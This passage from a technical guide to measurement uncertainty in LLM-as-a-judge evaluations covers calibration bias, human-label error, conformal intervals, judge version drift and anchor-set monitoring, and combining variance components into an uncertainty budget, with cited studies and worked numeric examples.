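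| PPI++, a calibration set for each model | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | +0.137 (+0.042 to +0.224) |

Both judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, wrongly favoured Qwen before any correction. Correcting them with Qwen's calibration set made the error 2.2 times as large for Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large for Gemma 4 31B. The 95% intervals lie entirely on the wrong side of zero, so a reader would confidently conclude that the worse model was better.

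The cause is a difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. If the tester assumes 98.8% for both, the formula attributes Gemma's missing passes to wrong answers. It then divides by Qwen's J of about 0.38, which multiplies the mistake by 2.6. Gemma's estimated accuracy came out at 24.4%. Fiedler derived a formula for the bias on system A when the calibration set comes from system B:

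bias = [θ_A(q₁A − q₁B) − (1 − θ_A)(q₀A − q₀B)] / J_B

With the biology figures it gives about −0.46, close to the actual error of −0.52.

Giving each model its own calibration set removed the confident wrong answer, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals became too wide to be useful because Mistral Large's J for Gemma was only 0.09. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead with no more labels than the shared calibration used, but it overstated Gemma's lead by about a factor of three.

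Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J with its interval. A large difference is a good reason not to share a calibration set, but sharing can still distort the comparison when the difference is small. On the maths questions, the interval for the difference included zero under both judges. The models' true accuracies differed by only 0.003, yet with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction put Gemma behind by 0.089 (interval −0.156 to −0.030).

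A tester who can't get labels for every system should at least add an uncertainty for the change of system. In the worked example, suppose the tester estimates from experience that sensitivity and specificity each vary between systems with a standard deviation of 0.05. Multiplying these by their coefficients gives components of 0.028 and 0.056, which raise the combined u from 0.060 to 0.086. The same caution applies to calibration sets made before an update to the judge.

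### Uncertainty in the human labels

The corrections so far treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues do so explicitly, assuming that people either agree or have settled their disagreements by a fixed rule. A metrologist would instead treat the labels as a reference standard with its own uncertainty.

For numeric scores, part of this uncertainty is already in the budget. If different people rate each calibration item, their random disagreement makes the human-minus-judge differences more variable and so increases s_D, and the budget needs no extra row for it. But if the same three people rate every item, their average severity shifts every difference by the same amount, and s_D doesn't change. If severity varies between suitable raters with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, using three raters leaves an uncertainty of 0.5/√3, or 0.29 points, more than twice the 0.14 in the earlier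 example. Reducing it requires more raters, even if each of them labels fewer items, because labelling more items with the same three people has no effect on it.

Labelling mistakes matter most when one verdict is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses are truly harmful and people mislabel 5% of responses at random. They correctly label 19 of the harmful responses, but they also label 49 of the 980 harmless ones as harmful. A perfect judge would fail only 19 of the 68 responses that people labelled harmful, so its specificity would appear to be 28%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would then change the judge's harm rate from 2%, which is correct, to 6.8%, the rate in the faulty labels. Asking several more people to check the 68 responses would remove most of the mistakes at little cost.

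Some disagreement involves no mistake. A rubric may not settle whether general advice about lock-picking counts as harmful, and a careful rater may find both answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they show that the usual labelling method hides it because raters have to choose one answer per item. In the invented example below, raters who accept both answers choose by a coin toss.

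| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced to choose "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 55% |
| Comment 2 | 55% | 45% | 0% | 55% |

The forced choices are identical even though the raters' opinions differ. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the opinions from forced choices unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem reasonable, for instance by offering a "maybe" option. A judge could also match the raters' opinions exactly and still appear to disagree with them. If it labeled every doubtful case "not toxic", it would label comment 1 toxic only 40% of the time.

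One recommendation is to ask both people and language model judges for every rating that could reasonably apply. Whoever uses the results can then decide how to treat doubtful cases. For comment 1, a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably be called toxic would use the percentage of raters who accept "toxic", which is 70%.

This affects which judge a tester picks. In one experiment on toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small second to last when measured against forced choices. Mistral Small was best when measured against the full sets of reasonable ratings, and Claude's consistency with human decisions was 30% worse. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the full sets.

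For a harm rating from 1 to 10, a tester could ask raters for the lowest and highest rating they consider defensible. If the lowest ratings average 4.4 and the highest 5.2, the rubric leaves the measurand undefined within that band. A clearer rubric would narrow the band, but more labels won't. The GUM's rule for a value known only to lie between two limits gives a Type B uncertainty of 0.4/√3, or 0.23 points.

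### Reliability statistics that need no labels

Human labels are expensive, so testers may want to use reliability statistics that don't need them. Educational testing has several. Zhu checked three by calculating each one twice, once on the judge's verdicts and once on error-free verdicts for the same answers. A statistic that measured the judge's accuracy should have been much better on the error-free verdicts.

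For KR-20 the two values were nearly identical, at 0.5223 and 0.5231. The formula shows why it can't isolate the judge:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j)/s²)

K is the number of checklist elements, p_j is the share of answers credited with element j, and s² is the variance of the answers' total scores. None of these terms describes differences between judges. KR-20 is high when answers that contain one element tend to contain the others too. In Zhu's set, the correlation between elements averaged 0.098, which implies a KR-20 of 0.52 regardless of who marks the answers.

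The near-perfect match was partly luck. If the judge had made errors at the same rates but at random, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47. But its errors were clustered, and crediting some answers with several missing elements at once made the elements look more closely related, which raised the coefficient again. Clustered errors can thus make a judge seem more reliable. In simulations, a judge with a 10% error rate had a KR-20 of 0.451, and one with a 20% error rate had 0.457 because its answers varied more in quality.

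The other two statistics, the dependability index from generalizability theory and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, look like measures of how accurate pass-or-fail decisions are. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass or fail matches the answer's true standing on a wider set of possible elements.

| Elements needed to pass | Judge's real accuracy | Dependability index, judge | Dependability index, error-free verdicts | Livingston–Lewis accuracy, error-free verdicts |
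|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 | 0.769 |

An error-free marker has an accuracy of 1 by definition, but it scores no higher than 0.85 on either statistic. The real judge even has a higher dependability index than the error-free marker at the two lower pass marks. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten elements as a sample and counts sampling variation as error. That suits an exam board, which could have set other questions, but not a tester who wants to know how well the judge applied this checklist.

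Zhu recommends reporting the judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates against correct labels, both overall and for each checklist line. Five of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting those five might remove more than a quarter of the errors.

### Conformal intervals for a single score

A corrected mean says little about any one response, and a tester may need to know how far to trust the judge's rating of one worrying item. Conformal prediction turns a calibration set into an interval for a single score. For a harm rating with 99 calibration items and a target of 90%, the basic version works like this:

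1. For each calibration item, calculate the absolute difference between the judge's rating and the human rating.
2. Sort the 99 differences from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th. In general, with n items and a permitted miss rate of α, it is number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Add that difference to the judge's rating of the new item, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

If the 90th difference is 2 points and the judge rates a new response 6, the interval runs from 4 to 8. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the judge's error distribution, only that the calibration items and the new item are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The human rating of the new item then lies within the interval with probability at least 1 − α.

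Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine more elaborate versions on scales from 1 to 5. These versions use the probabilities the judge assigns to every possible rating, so the interval can be wider for items where the judge's rating is uncertain. The researchers used half of the items in each dataset for calibration and half for testing, in 30 random splits. They considered R2CCP the best compromise between width and coverage, and the table gives its results with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a coverage target of 90%.

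| What the judge rated | Items | Mean width (at most 4) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of summaries | 1,600 | 0.69 | 90.9% |
| Relevance of summaries | 1,600 | 1.97 | 89.7% |
| Coherence of summaries | 1,600 | 2.62 | 89.6% |
| Reasoning on maths problems | About 200 | 2.15 | 85.1% |
| Reasoning on reading questions | About 200 | 2.96 | 85.9% |

For coherence, the interval covers about two thirds of the scale. A rating that uncertain can separate terrible summaries from excellent ones but not much else. The judges in this study are now old, and better ones should give narrower intervals.

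Sheng and colleagues attribute the low coverage on reasoning to small calibration sets, and coverage rose when they used more items. But the mathematical guarantee also holds for small sets, so a shortfall that persists over 30 random splits suggests that the more elaborate methods, as implemented, did not fully meet its conditions. Widening each interval to the nearest possible ratings, for example from 2.2–3.9 to 2–4, brought coverage close to or above 90% in most cases.

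The middle of the interval was also a better estimate than the judge's rating. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o mini's ratings differed from the human ratings by an average of 1.98 points, and the midpoints differed by 0.49. Using the midpoints raised the rank correlation with the human ratings only from 0.22 to 0.33, so most of the gain probably came from removing the judge's bias.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all items, so it may not hold for the items that matter most. Suppose 95% of responses are harmless, and the intervals contain the human rating for 94% of the harmless responses but only 14% of the harmful ones. Overall coverage is still 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.90. A tester can guard against poor coverage of harmful responses by calibrating separately on responses that look harmful, if there are enough of them.

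Exchangeability also fails in common situations, such as when a new system under test or a new technique for getting around refusals produces responses that could not have come from the old calibration set. The guarantee concerns the rating that the same kind of raters would give, so any bias those raters have carries over into the intervals.

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) calculates a separate conformal interval for each judge in a panel. If three intervals each have 90% coverage and a tester reports only the range where all three overlap, that range is guaranteed to contain the human rating only 70% of the time, because each interval can miss on different items.

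A conformal interval for one item doesn't belong in the budget for a mean. It describes how far a single human rating may be from the judge's score, perhaps 2 points either way, and most of that scatter averages out over many items. In the earlier example with 1,000 test items and 100 calibration items, the expanded uncertainty of the corrected mean was only 0.28 points.

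## Changes in the judge over time

A correction from a calibration set applies to the judge as it was when it scored that set. If the judge has become harsher since then, the correction is out of date. A judge can drift, meaning that the way it scores the same items changes over time, even if its name stays the same.

### What can change under one name

A provider may change a model between two tests without changing its name. It may train the model further, store its weights with fewer digits to save money, edit the hidden instructions it places before every prompt, or move the model to different chips or software.

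To find out how often this happens, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) for more than four months in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). Every hour, they sent each endpoint a one-token prompt and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so they used a statistical test to look for lasting shifts in the averages. The test found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Fireworks changed each endpoint about 2.2 times a year, and Chutes, which served 71 of the 189, about 0.8 times.

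The test can detect a single step of extra training, so many of these changes may have had no visible effect on ratings. The sample also leaves out most commercial endpoints, because only 23% of those on OpenRouter, a large gateway to model providers, return token probabilities. But hidden prompts also change in closed products. Chauvin and colleagues note that the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt on three occasions in 2025.

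The tester's parser can also shift the scores. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had pairs of judges debate which of two responses was better, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But when their program could not read a judge's first reply, it recorded "A", and when it could not read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. The program had not saved the raw replies, so the researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

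A new judge version can trigger the same problem. Suppose the parser records a 1 whenever it finds no rating, and the new version formats 5% of its replies in a way the parser can't read. A mean harm rating of 4.2 would then fall by about 0.05 × 3.2 = 0.16 points, even though the ratings in the judge's replies haven't changed. Saving every raw reply and reporting the share of unreadable ones makes this easy to catch.

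Sometimes a tester can't keep the old settings. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's list of retired models and features, shows that the API version of 21 October 2026 removed the temperature setting. A tester who ran an older Claude judge at temperature zero therefore can't run its successor at that setting.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

If a chatbot's mean harm rating rises from 4.2 in March to 4.7 in September, the chatbot or the judge may have changed. A tester who saved the March responses can have the September judge score them again. If their new mean is 4.6, the judge accounts for 0.4 points of the rise and the chatbot for about 0.1. This comparison needs no human labels, but it assumes that the judge's scores shifted by the same amount on both sets of responses. That may be false if the change in the judge affects some kinds of response more than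 others.

*PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" for another problem, in which the judge stays the same but agrees less with people because it now sees different cases. Rescoring old responses would not reveal this change. The remedy is to collect new human labels for a calibration set that resembles the current cases.

### Three kinds of version change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether it is enough to treat a new judge as harsher or more lenient than the old one and subtract the difference. They took three pairs of open-weight models from the same families and had the old and new versions score the same research proposals, adapted from machine learning conference submissions. Of these proposals, 48 served as anchors, some chosen for being clean or seriously flawed. The other 300 formed the pool, though some results use only 220 of them.

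They model a judge's score as

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Here each z is the judge's assessment of one criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and each w is the weight it gives that criterion. b is an offset, and g turns the total into a rating. A new version of the judge can change any of these.

| What changes | Effect on scores | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| The offset b (moved origin) | All scores shift together and keep their order | Correct the scores using anchors |
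| The weights w (changed order) | Some items overtake others | Rescore the old items with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
| The slope of g (lost resolution) | Different items get nearly the same score | Reject the judge, at least with this prompt |

A correction formula can't undo a change in order. If the old judge gave two responses a 5 each and the new one gives them a 4 and a 7, no function of the old score can produce both new scores.

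The three pairs roughly matched the three classes. The next table gives shifts in standard deviations of the scores. Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) is 1 when two sets of scores put all items in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
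| Shift on the pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter (may be zero) | 0.45 more lenient |
| Rank correlation, old with new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Lowest rank correlation between two runs of one version | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Main change | Origin | Order | Resolution |

Qwen's change comes closest to a simple shift. In repeated trials, a correction fitted to 40 or more pool items typically removed about 80% of the shift in the mean. But the correlation of 0.61 between versions is lower than the correlation between two runs of either version, so the order of the items changed too. Under the strict form of Zhang and Yang's rule, this would require rescoring. A linear correction removed less than 8% of the item-by-item variation in the gap between versions. Correcting Qwen's scores is reasonable for a budget that covers only a mean, but the corrected score of any single item would still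 be unreliable.

Gemma's average score shifted only slightly because large shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the highest-rated third. This was probably an improvement, since Gemma 4's scores tracked the reviewers' soundness ratings more closely than any other judge's in the study. Even so, switching to a better judge can make old scores unusable, because the tester can't convert them to the new scale. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) adds that a new version can be better on average and still get some items wrong that the old one got right.

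Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and the number of defects it listed distinguished the clean anchors from the flawed ones, so it failed only at turning its assessment into a number. A tester who looked only at the mean would have concluded that the judge had become more lenient and applied a correction to a nearly constant score. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread, and the same version could still tell good code from bad, so the failure is specific to this combination of model, prompt and task.

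Zhang and Yang propose that testers check a new version of a judge before adopting it, using about 200 judge calls on anchors. The tester rejects the judge if more than half its scores are identical or it barely separates good anchors from bad ones. The tester then checks whether ranks changed more than they would between repeated runs. If the order has held but the two versions disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions, the tester corrects the scores. The thresholds were set after most of the data had been collected, so two later trials on commercial models are more informative. Both trials resulted in a recommendation to correct the scores, one for a GPT-5.5 judge that was stricter than GPT-5.4 and the other for a larger DeepSeek model that was more lenient than the smaller one.

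### How far scores move between versions

*LLM Judges as Raters* included five comparisons between an older and a newer judge. The hypotheses and analyses were preregistered, or fixed before data collection. In all five comparisons, the shift in severity was larger than chance could plausibly explain.

| Change of judge | Shift in mean essay score (0 to 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
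| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Scaled to a 1-to-10 range, the largest shift would be 1.2 points. Sonnet shifted in one direction at one update and further in the opposite direction at the next, so a model family's past shifts don't predict the direction of its next one. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so part of each shift could have come from the platform's software. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five comparisons, although the study had predicted that only severity would change.

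Newer models can differ even more. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave papers under review at the ICLR 2027 conference to successive versions of commercial models, with the same prompt and a 1-to-4 rating scale. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers 3 or higher, while Opus 5.5 rated 10% that highly. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved up in either comparison. Rerunning the same version on a set of about 24 papers moved at most five of them across the threshold of 3.

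The two Opus versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 between their percentile estimates on another 57 papers. A conference could therefore take each version's top 30%, and Guo found that this made the versions agree much more often. This rule would not help a safety tester, because it always passes the same share of responses and so can't show whether a system meets a fixed limit.

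Telling the judge to be more generous may not help either. On 22 papers, the gap between the two Opus versions was 68 percentage points under the original prompt. When Guo told both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the gap was 79 points on those papers and two more. Part of the gap comes from what the judge writes before it gives a rating. Guo removed the scores from the written reviews and had both versions rate each review. Averaged over the two raters, the share of high ratings was 35 points lower for reviews written by Opus 5.5 than for reviews written by Opus 4.6.

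### Monitoring with an anchor set

A company that scores its chatbot's replies every day needs to know quickly whether a falling score means a worse chatbot or a stricter judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a method based on an anchor set, a fixed set of items that the judge scores repeatedly.

1. Before monitoring starts, the tester sets aside items with human labels, 200 in the main experiments. The judge scores them all, and the average gap between its scores and the human labels becomes the baseline.
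2. During monitoring, the judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor for every five new items.
3. A sequential test, which stays valid however often someone looks at it, compares the new gaps with the baseline. It raises an alarm if the judge has become stricter or more lenient.
4. A separate test watches the scores of new items and raises an alarm if quality seems to have fallen.
5. If only the anchor alarm sounds, or it sounds before the quality alarm or within a set number of items after it, the method attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise it attributes a quality alarm to the system under test.

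The attribution works because the anchors, which are old responses and their human labels, never change. A worse chatbot affects only the new responses.

The sequential test works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets before each rescored anchor that the gap has moved in a particular direction. For a bet that the judge has become stricter, the stake is multiplied by

1 + λ × (baseline gap − new gap)

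where λ is the size of the bet and both gaps are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the expected stake stays at 1. The probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. Li ran ten such bets at once, one in each direction for five rating criteria, which limits the total false-alarm probability to 10%.

If the baseline gap is 0.5 and a stricter judge lowers it to 0.425, then with λ = 2 each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.15 on average. The stake would reach 100 after 33 anchors if every gap were exactly 0.425. Real gaps vary, so detection takes longer.

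Li tested two changes to the judge. One replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The other kept the model but used a stricter prompt. Each run simulated a stream of 1,200 items from one of two datasets.

| | HelpSteer2 (chatbot responses) | TL;DR (summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| New version detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Strict prompt attributed to the judge | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
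| False alarms when nothing changed, anchor test | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms when nothing changed, repeated z-test | 75% | 67% |

The z-test is the usual way to check whether an average has moved, and Li says that repeating it after every observation is standard industry practice. One test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but 27 independent tests would have a 75% chance of at least one. A monitor that tests after every anchor runs well over a hundred tests, though successive tests overlap and are far from independent.

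The 60 runs replay a single version change with different random draws, so they don't show that the method would catch other changes. Detection also depends heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 new items, the test caught the new version in only 4 of 60 runs on either dataset. There were no wrong attributions for this change, partly because a more lenient judge can't trigger an alarm for falling quality.

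The strict prompt is a harder test of attribution because it makes a healthy chatbot look worse. Attribution was correct in 110 of the 120 runs with a wait of up to 300 items for the anchor alarm, and in 91 with a wait of 50 items. In half of the 120 runs the chatbot had also become worse. Li still counted "judge" as the right answer in those runs, reasoning that nobody can trust the quality alarm until the tester has recalibrated the judge. A real decline in the chatbot could therefore go unconfirmed for some time.

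A tester who evaluates a system only before each release can have both versions of the judge score the same anchors once and compare the scores with a single paired test, instead of monitoring the judge continuously. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100 essays.

### Drift in the uncertainty budget

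Suppose a new judge scores 100 anchors an average of 0.40 points lower than the old one, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.9. To compare new scores with old ones, the tester adds 0.40 to the new mean and enters the standard uncertainty of that correction, 0.9/√100 = 0.09, in the budget. In the essay study, a correction based on 100 essays removed the 133-point shift almost exactly on average and left a standard deviation of 6.6 points, or about 0.06 on a 1-to-10 scale.

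If the anchors have human labels, the tester can instead calculate a new calibration correction for the new judge. The labels are still valid, so this requires only 100 new judge calls. The new correction already includes the shift, so adding the 0.40 as well would count it twice.

The shift on the anchors may differ from the shift on the test items. The GPT-5.5 judge was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on Zhang and Yang's anchors but 0.73 stricter on the pool. Across the four pairs they tested on both, the pool shift was between about 0.4 and 1.6 times the anchor shift. For a measured anchor shift of 0.40, those ratios give a shift on the test items of 0.16 to 0.64. Treating this range as a bound of ±0.24 gives a Type B uncertainty of 0.24/√3, or 0.14. Anchors drawn at random from the tester's own items would probably justify a smaller figure.

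The budget also needs a Type B allowance for changes since the last anchor check, which nobody has measured. If changes arrive at a rate of r per year, are equally likely to go either way, and have a typical (root-mean-square) size of s points, then after t years

u = s × √(r × t)

There is little evidence for choosing r and s. For r, one change a year is in the middle of the range that Chauvin and colleagues found for the busiest providers. For s, the five shifts in the essay study have a root mean square of 90 points out of 1,000, or 0.81 on a 1-to-10 scale. With these values, the allowance is 0.11 points one week after the last check, 0.23 after a month and 0.41 after three months.

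| Source | Evaluation | Basis | u (scale points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured shift on 100 anchors | Type A | 0.9 ÷ √100 | 0.09 |
| Anchors differ from test items | Type B | 0.24 ÷ √3 | 0.14 |
| Unmeasured change, one week | Type B | 0.81 × √(1/52) | 0.11 |
| Drift, combined | | | 0.20 |

The allowance is probably too large for a judge whose provider promises not to change it, because 0.81 comes from full version upgrades and silent changes should usually be smaller. It also describes the risk crudely. In most weeks nothing changes, but occasionally the scores jump by a point, so doubling u does not give a dependable 95% interval. Rescoring the anchors on the day of the test is much better than relying on the allowance and takes little effort.

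### Pinning a version

Pinning means requesting one exact version of a model instead of whichever version is current. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. Some of its older models also had short names that pointed to the latest dated snapshot, so a tester who used one of those names had not pinned the model.

With a pinned judge, the tester decides when to change versions and can run the anchor check first. Pinning reduces the Type B allowance but doesn't eliminate it, because the provider's hardware and software can still change. Pinning also doesn't address the problem in *PromptOps*, where a fixed judge scores new kinds of cases.

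A pinned version is usable only as long as the provider serves it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Kohli's nine judges, was retired from Anthropic's own platforms on 30 November 2026, about 14 months after the date in its name, and Opus 4.5 is due to follow on 22 January 2027. Anthropic keeps the weights of retired models but doesn't offer them to customers. Other platforms set their own retirement dates, sometimes with little warning. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to the essay study between its Portuguese and English halves.

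After a company retires a judge, nobody outside the company can measure how the old judge differs from its replacement on a new item, so the tester has to run both versions on the anchors during the notice period. If the new judge ranks the items in a different order, the old scores can't be converted, and the tester can compare with earlier results only by having the new judge score the earlier responses, if someone saved them. A tester can avoid forced retirement by using an open-weight judge and keeping a copy of the weights and the software that runs them.

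## Combining the components into one stated uncertainty

The basic rule for combining the rows of an uncertainty budget into one number is to take the root sum of squares. The tester also has to know what to divide each variance by, which rows overlap, and which rows to include for a particular claim. Messing worked out these divisors for language model judges, under the name "total evaluation error", and checked how often the usual error bars fail.

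### Messing's model and projection formula

The model treats a score as a sum of effects. For item i, wording v, temperature h, judge m and repeat r, it reads

Y = μ + α_i + φ_v + τ_h + λ_m + (αφ)_iv + (ατ)_ih + (φτ)_vh + (αλ)_im + (φλ)_vm + ε_ivhm + ρ_ivhmr

Here μ is the overall mean. The next four terms are the separate effects of the item, the wording, the temperature and the judge. Each of the five terms in parentheses is an interaction between two of these. ε covers more complicated combinations, and ρ is the noise between repeats of an identical call.

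If the effects are independent, their variances add. A mean over N items, V wordings, M judges and R repeats, all at one temperature, then has the variance

u² = σ_α²/N + σ_φ²/V + σ_λ²/M + σ_αφ²/(N × V) + σ_ατ²/N + σ_φτ²/V + σ_αλ²/(N × M) + σ_φλ²/(V × M) + σ_ε²/(N × V × M) + σ_ρ²/(N × V × M × R)

Each variance is divided by the number of separate draws of that effect. Adding items shrinks every term with an N in its denominator, but not the four terms without one, which all involve the wording or the judge.

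An earlier version of the formula left out σ_λ²/M, the term for judges' general severity. On the AILuminate safety items, general severity made up 43.8% of the variance of the safe rate, so omitting the term would make u 25% too small.

The variances have to come from a pilot study. Messing suggests at least 30 items, three wordings and five repeats, or 450 calls with one judge. To test how reliable such a pilot is, Messing used a small subset of a 54,000-call study to predict the full study's variance. The prediction was within 5.8% for pairwise comparisons. For ratings it was 25.5% too low, which makes u about 14% too low. Using variances from a different model is much riskier. In simulations, components estimated on a steady model and applied to a noisy one were off by 55% to 59%, and the errors were larger in the other direction.

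### Fixed and random factors

A factor is fixed if the claim covers only the levels the tester used, and random if those levels stand for a larger set. A judge's severity is therefore part of the measurand if the judge is fixed, and an error that counts as uncertainty if the judge is random.

Messing treats items and wordings as random but the judge and the temperature as fixed, because testers choose a judge deliberately and set the temperature as they would a dose. The σ_λ²/M term still widens the interval to allow for other judges. Messing accepts that the wider interval is too cautious for a claim about one particular panel. In simulations, such intervals contained the panel's own mean 99% to 100% of the time. To make a claim about that panel alone, the tester should hold the judges and wordings fixed and resample only the items.

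Messing's σ_λ² term is too small for a claim about other judges. Messing divides the sum of the judges' squared deviations from their mean by the number of judges, M. Estimating the variance in a wider set of judges requires dividing by M − 1 instead, which makes the term 50% larger when there are three judges.

Even with a better divisor, scores from three judges can show that severity varies but barely limit how large the variation might be. Suppose the mean scores of three judges have a standard deviation of 0.25 points. If severity follows a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.13 to 1.57. With ten judges and the same 0.25, it would run from 0.17 to 0.46. A pilot with ten judges on a few dozen items would improve the estimate with little extra scoring, since the judges don't all have to score the full test.

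### How often the usual intervals miss

The usual 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 × s/√N, does not account for the choice of wording and judge. Messing had data for five wordings, three judges and three temperatures, so a tester could have picked any of 45 combinations. For each one, Messing calculated the interval the tester would have reported and checked whether it contained the target. On the safety and ideology items, the target was the mean over all 45 combinations. On MMLU, which has an answer key and no judge, Messing used three systems under test instead of three judges, and the target was each system's own mean.

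| Data | Usual interval contains the target | Interval with wording and judge variance |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 93% | 93% |
| AILuminate, safe or unsafe | 80% | 93% |
| Political responses, rated 1 to 5 for ideology | 49% | 93% |
| The same ratings, revised analysis | 42% | 89% |

On the safety items, 9 of the 45 possible testers would have published an interval that missed, compared with more than half on the ideology ratings.

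The true failure rate is probably higher for most claims that testers make. The target was a mean over the same items that every combination scored, so the choice of items could not cause any error, although the usual interval allows for that error. Each judge's scores were also part of the target, which pulls the target towards that judge. However, the 45 combinations involve only three judges, and a different three could have given quite different percentages. The 93% for the wider intervals is also somewhat optimistic, because their width came from the same data.

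Adding items narrows the usual interval around the average for one judge and one wording, so the interval becomes less likely to contain the true mean. In a simulation where wordings, temperatures and judges all varied equally, it contained the true mean 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% of the time with 2,000. Allowing for wording raised coverage to about 52%, allowing for wording and judges raised it to about 84%, and it reached 95% only when temperature was included too. Messing also built intervals from one judge's scores of real Chatbot Arena matches under one wording. Coverage of the mean over all three judges and five wordings declined less there, falling to 78% by 2,000 matches.

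### A worked budget

In an invented example, a chatbot gets a mean harm rating of 2.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, from one judge with one wording that rated 200 items once each. The ratings have a standard deviation of 2.01 points. Repeat ratings show that run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 0.9, which leaves 1.8 for differences between items, because the variances add. In a pilot, the mean rating had a standard deviation of 0.12 across wordings and 0.25 across judges. The measurand is the mean over acceptable judges and wordings, for test cases like these.

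| Source | Basis | u (scale points) | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 1.8 ÷ √200 | 0.127 | 17% |
| Repeated runs | 0.9 ÷ √200 | 0.064 | 4% |
| Prompt wording | 0.12 ÷ √1 | 0.120 | 15% |
| Judge model | 0.25 ÷ √1 | 0.250 | 64% |
| Combined, u_c | Root sum of squares | 0.312 | |
| Expanded, U | 2 × 0.312 | 0.62 | |

A tester who included only items and repeated runs would get u = 0.142 and report 2.60 ± 0.28. With all four rows, the result is 2.60 ± 0.62. The smaller u is 54% below the larger one, which is close to what Messing found on real safety and ideology data, where the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. If the effects are normally distributed, the ± 0.28 interval would contain the measurand about 63% of the time. With 2,000 items, that share would fall to about 25%.

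The next table compares ways of spending more effort.

| Design | Judge calls | u |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, 200 items | 200 | 0.312 |
| One judge, 2,000 items | 2,000 | 0.281 |
| Three judges, each rating all 200 items | 600 | 0.230 |
| Three judges, each rating a third of the 200 items | 200 | 0.236 |
| Three judges and three wordings in every combination, 200 items | 1,800 | 0.206 |

Using ten times as many items reduces u by a tenth, while adding two judges reduces it by a quarter. Splitting the 200 items among three judges reduces u almost as much as having all three rate every item, and it needs no more calls than the original test. Messing found a similar pattern on AILuminate. Moving from one wording and one judge to three of each cut the projected standard error by 49% but took nine times as many calls. The full experiment, with five wordings and eight repeats, took 120 times as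 many calls as the simplest design and cut the error by only another 5%.

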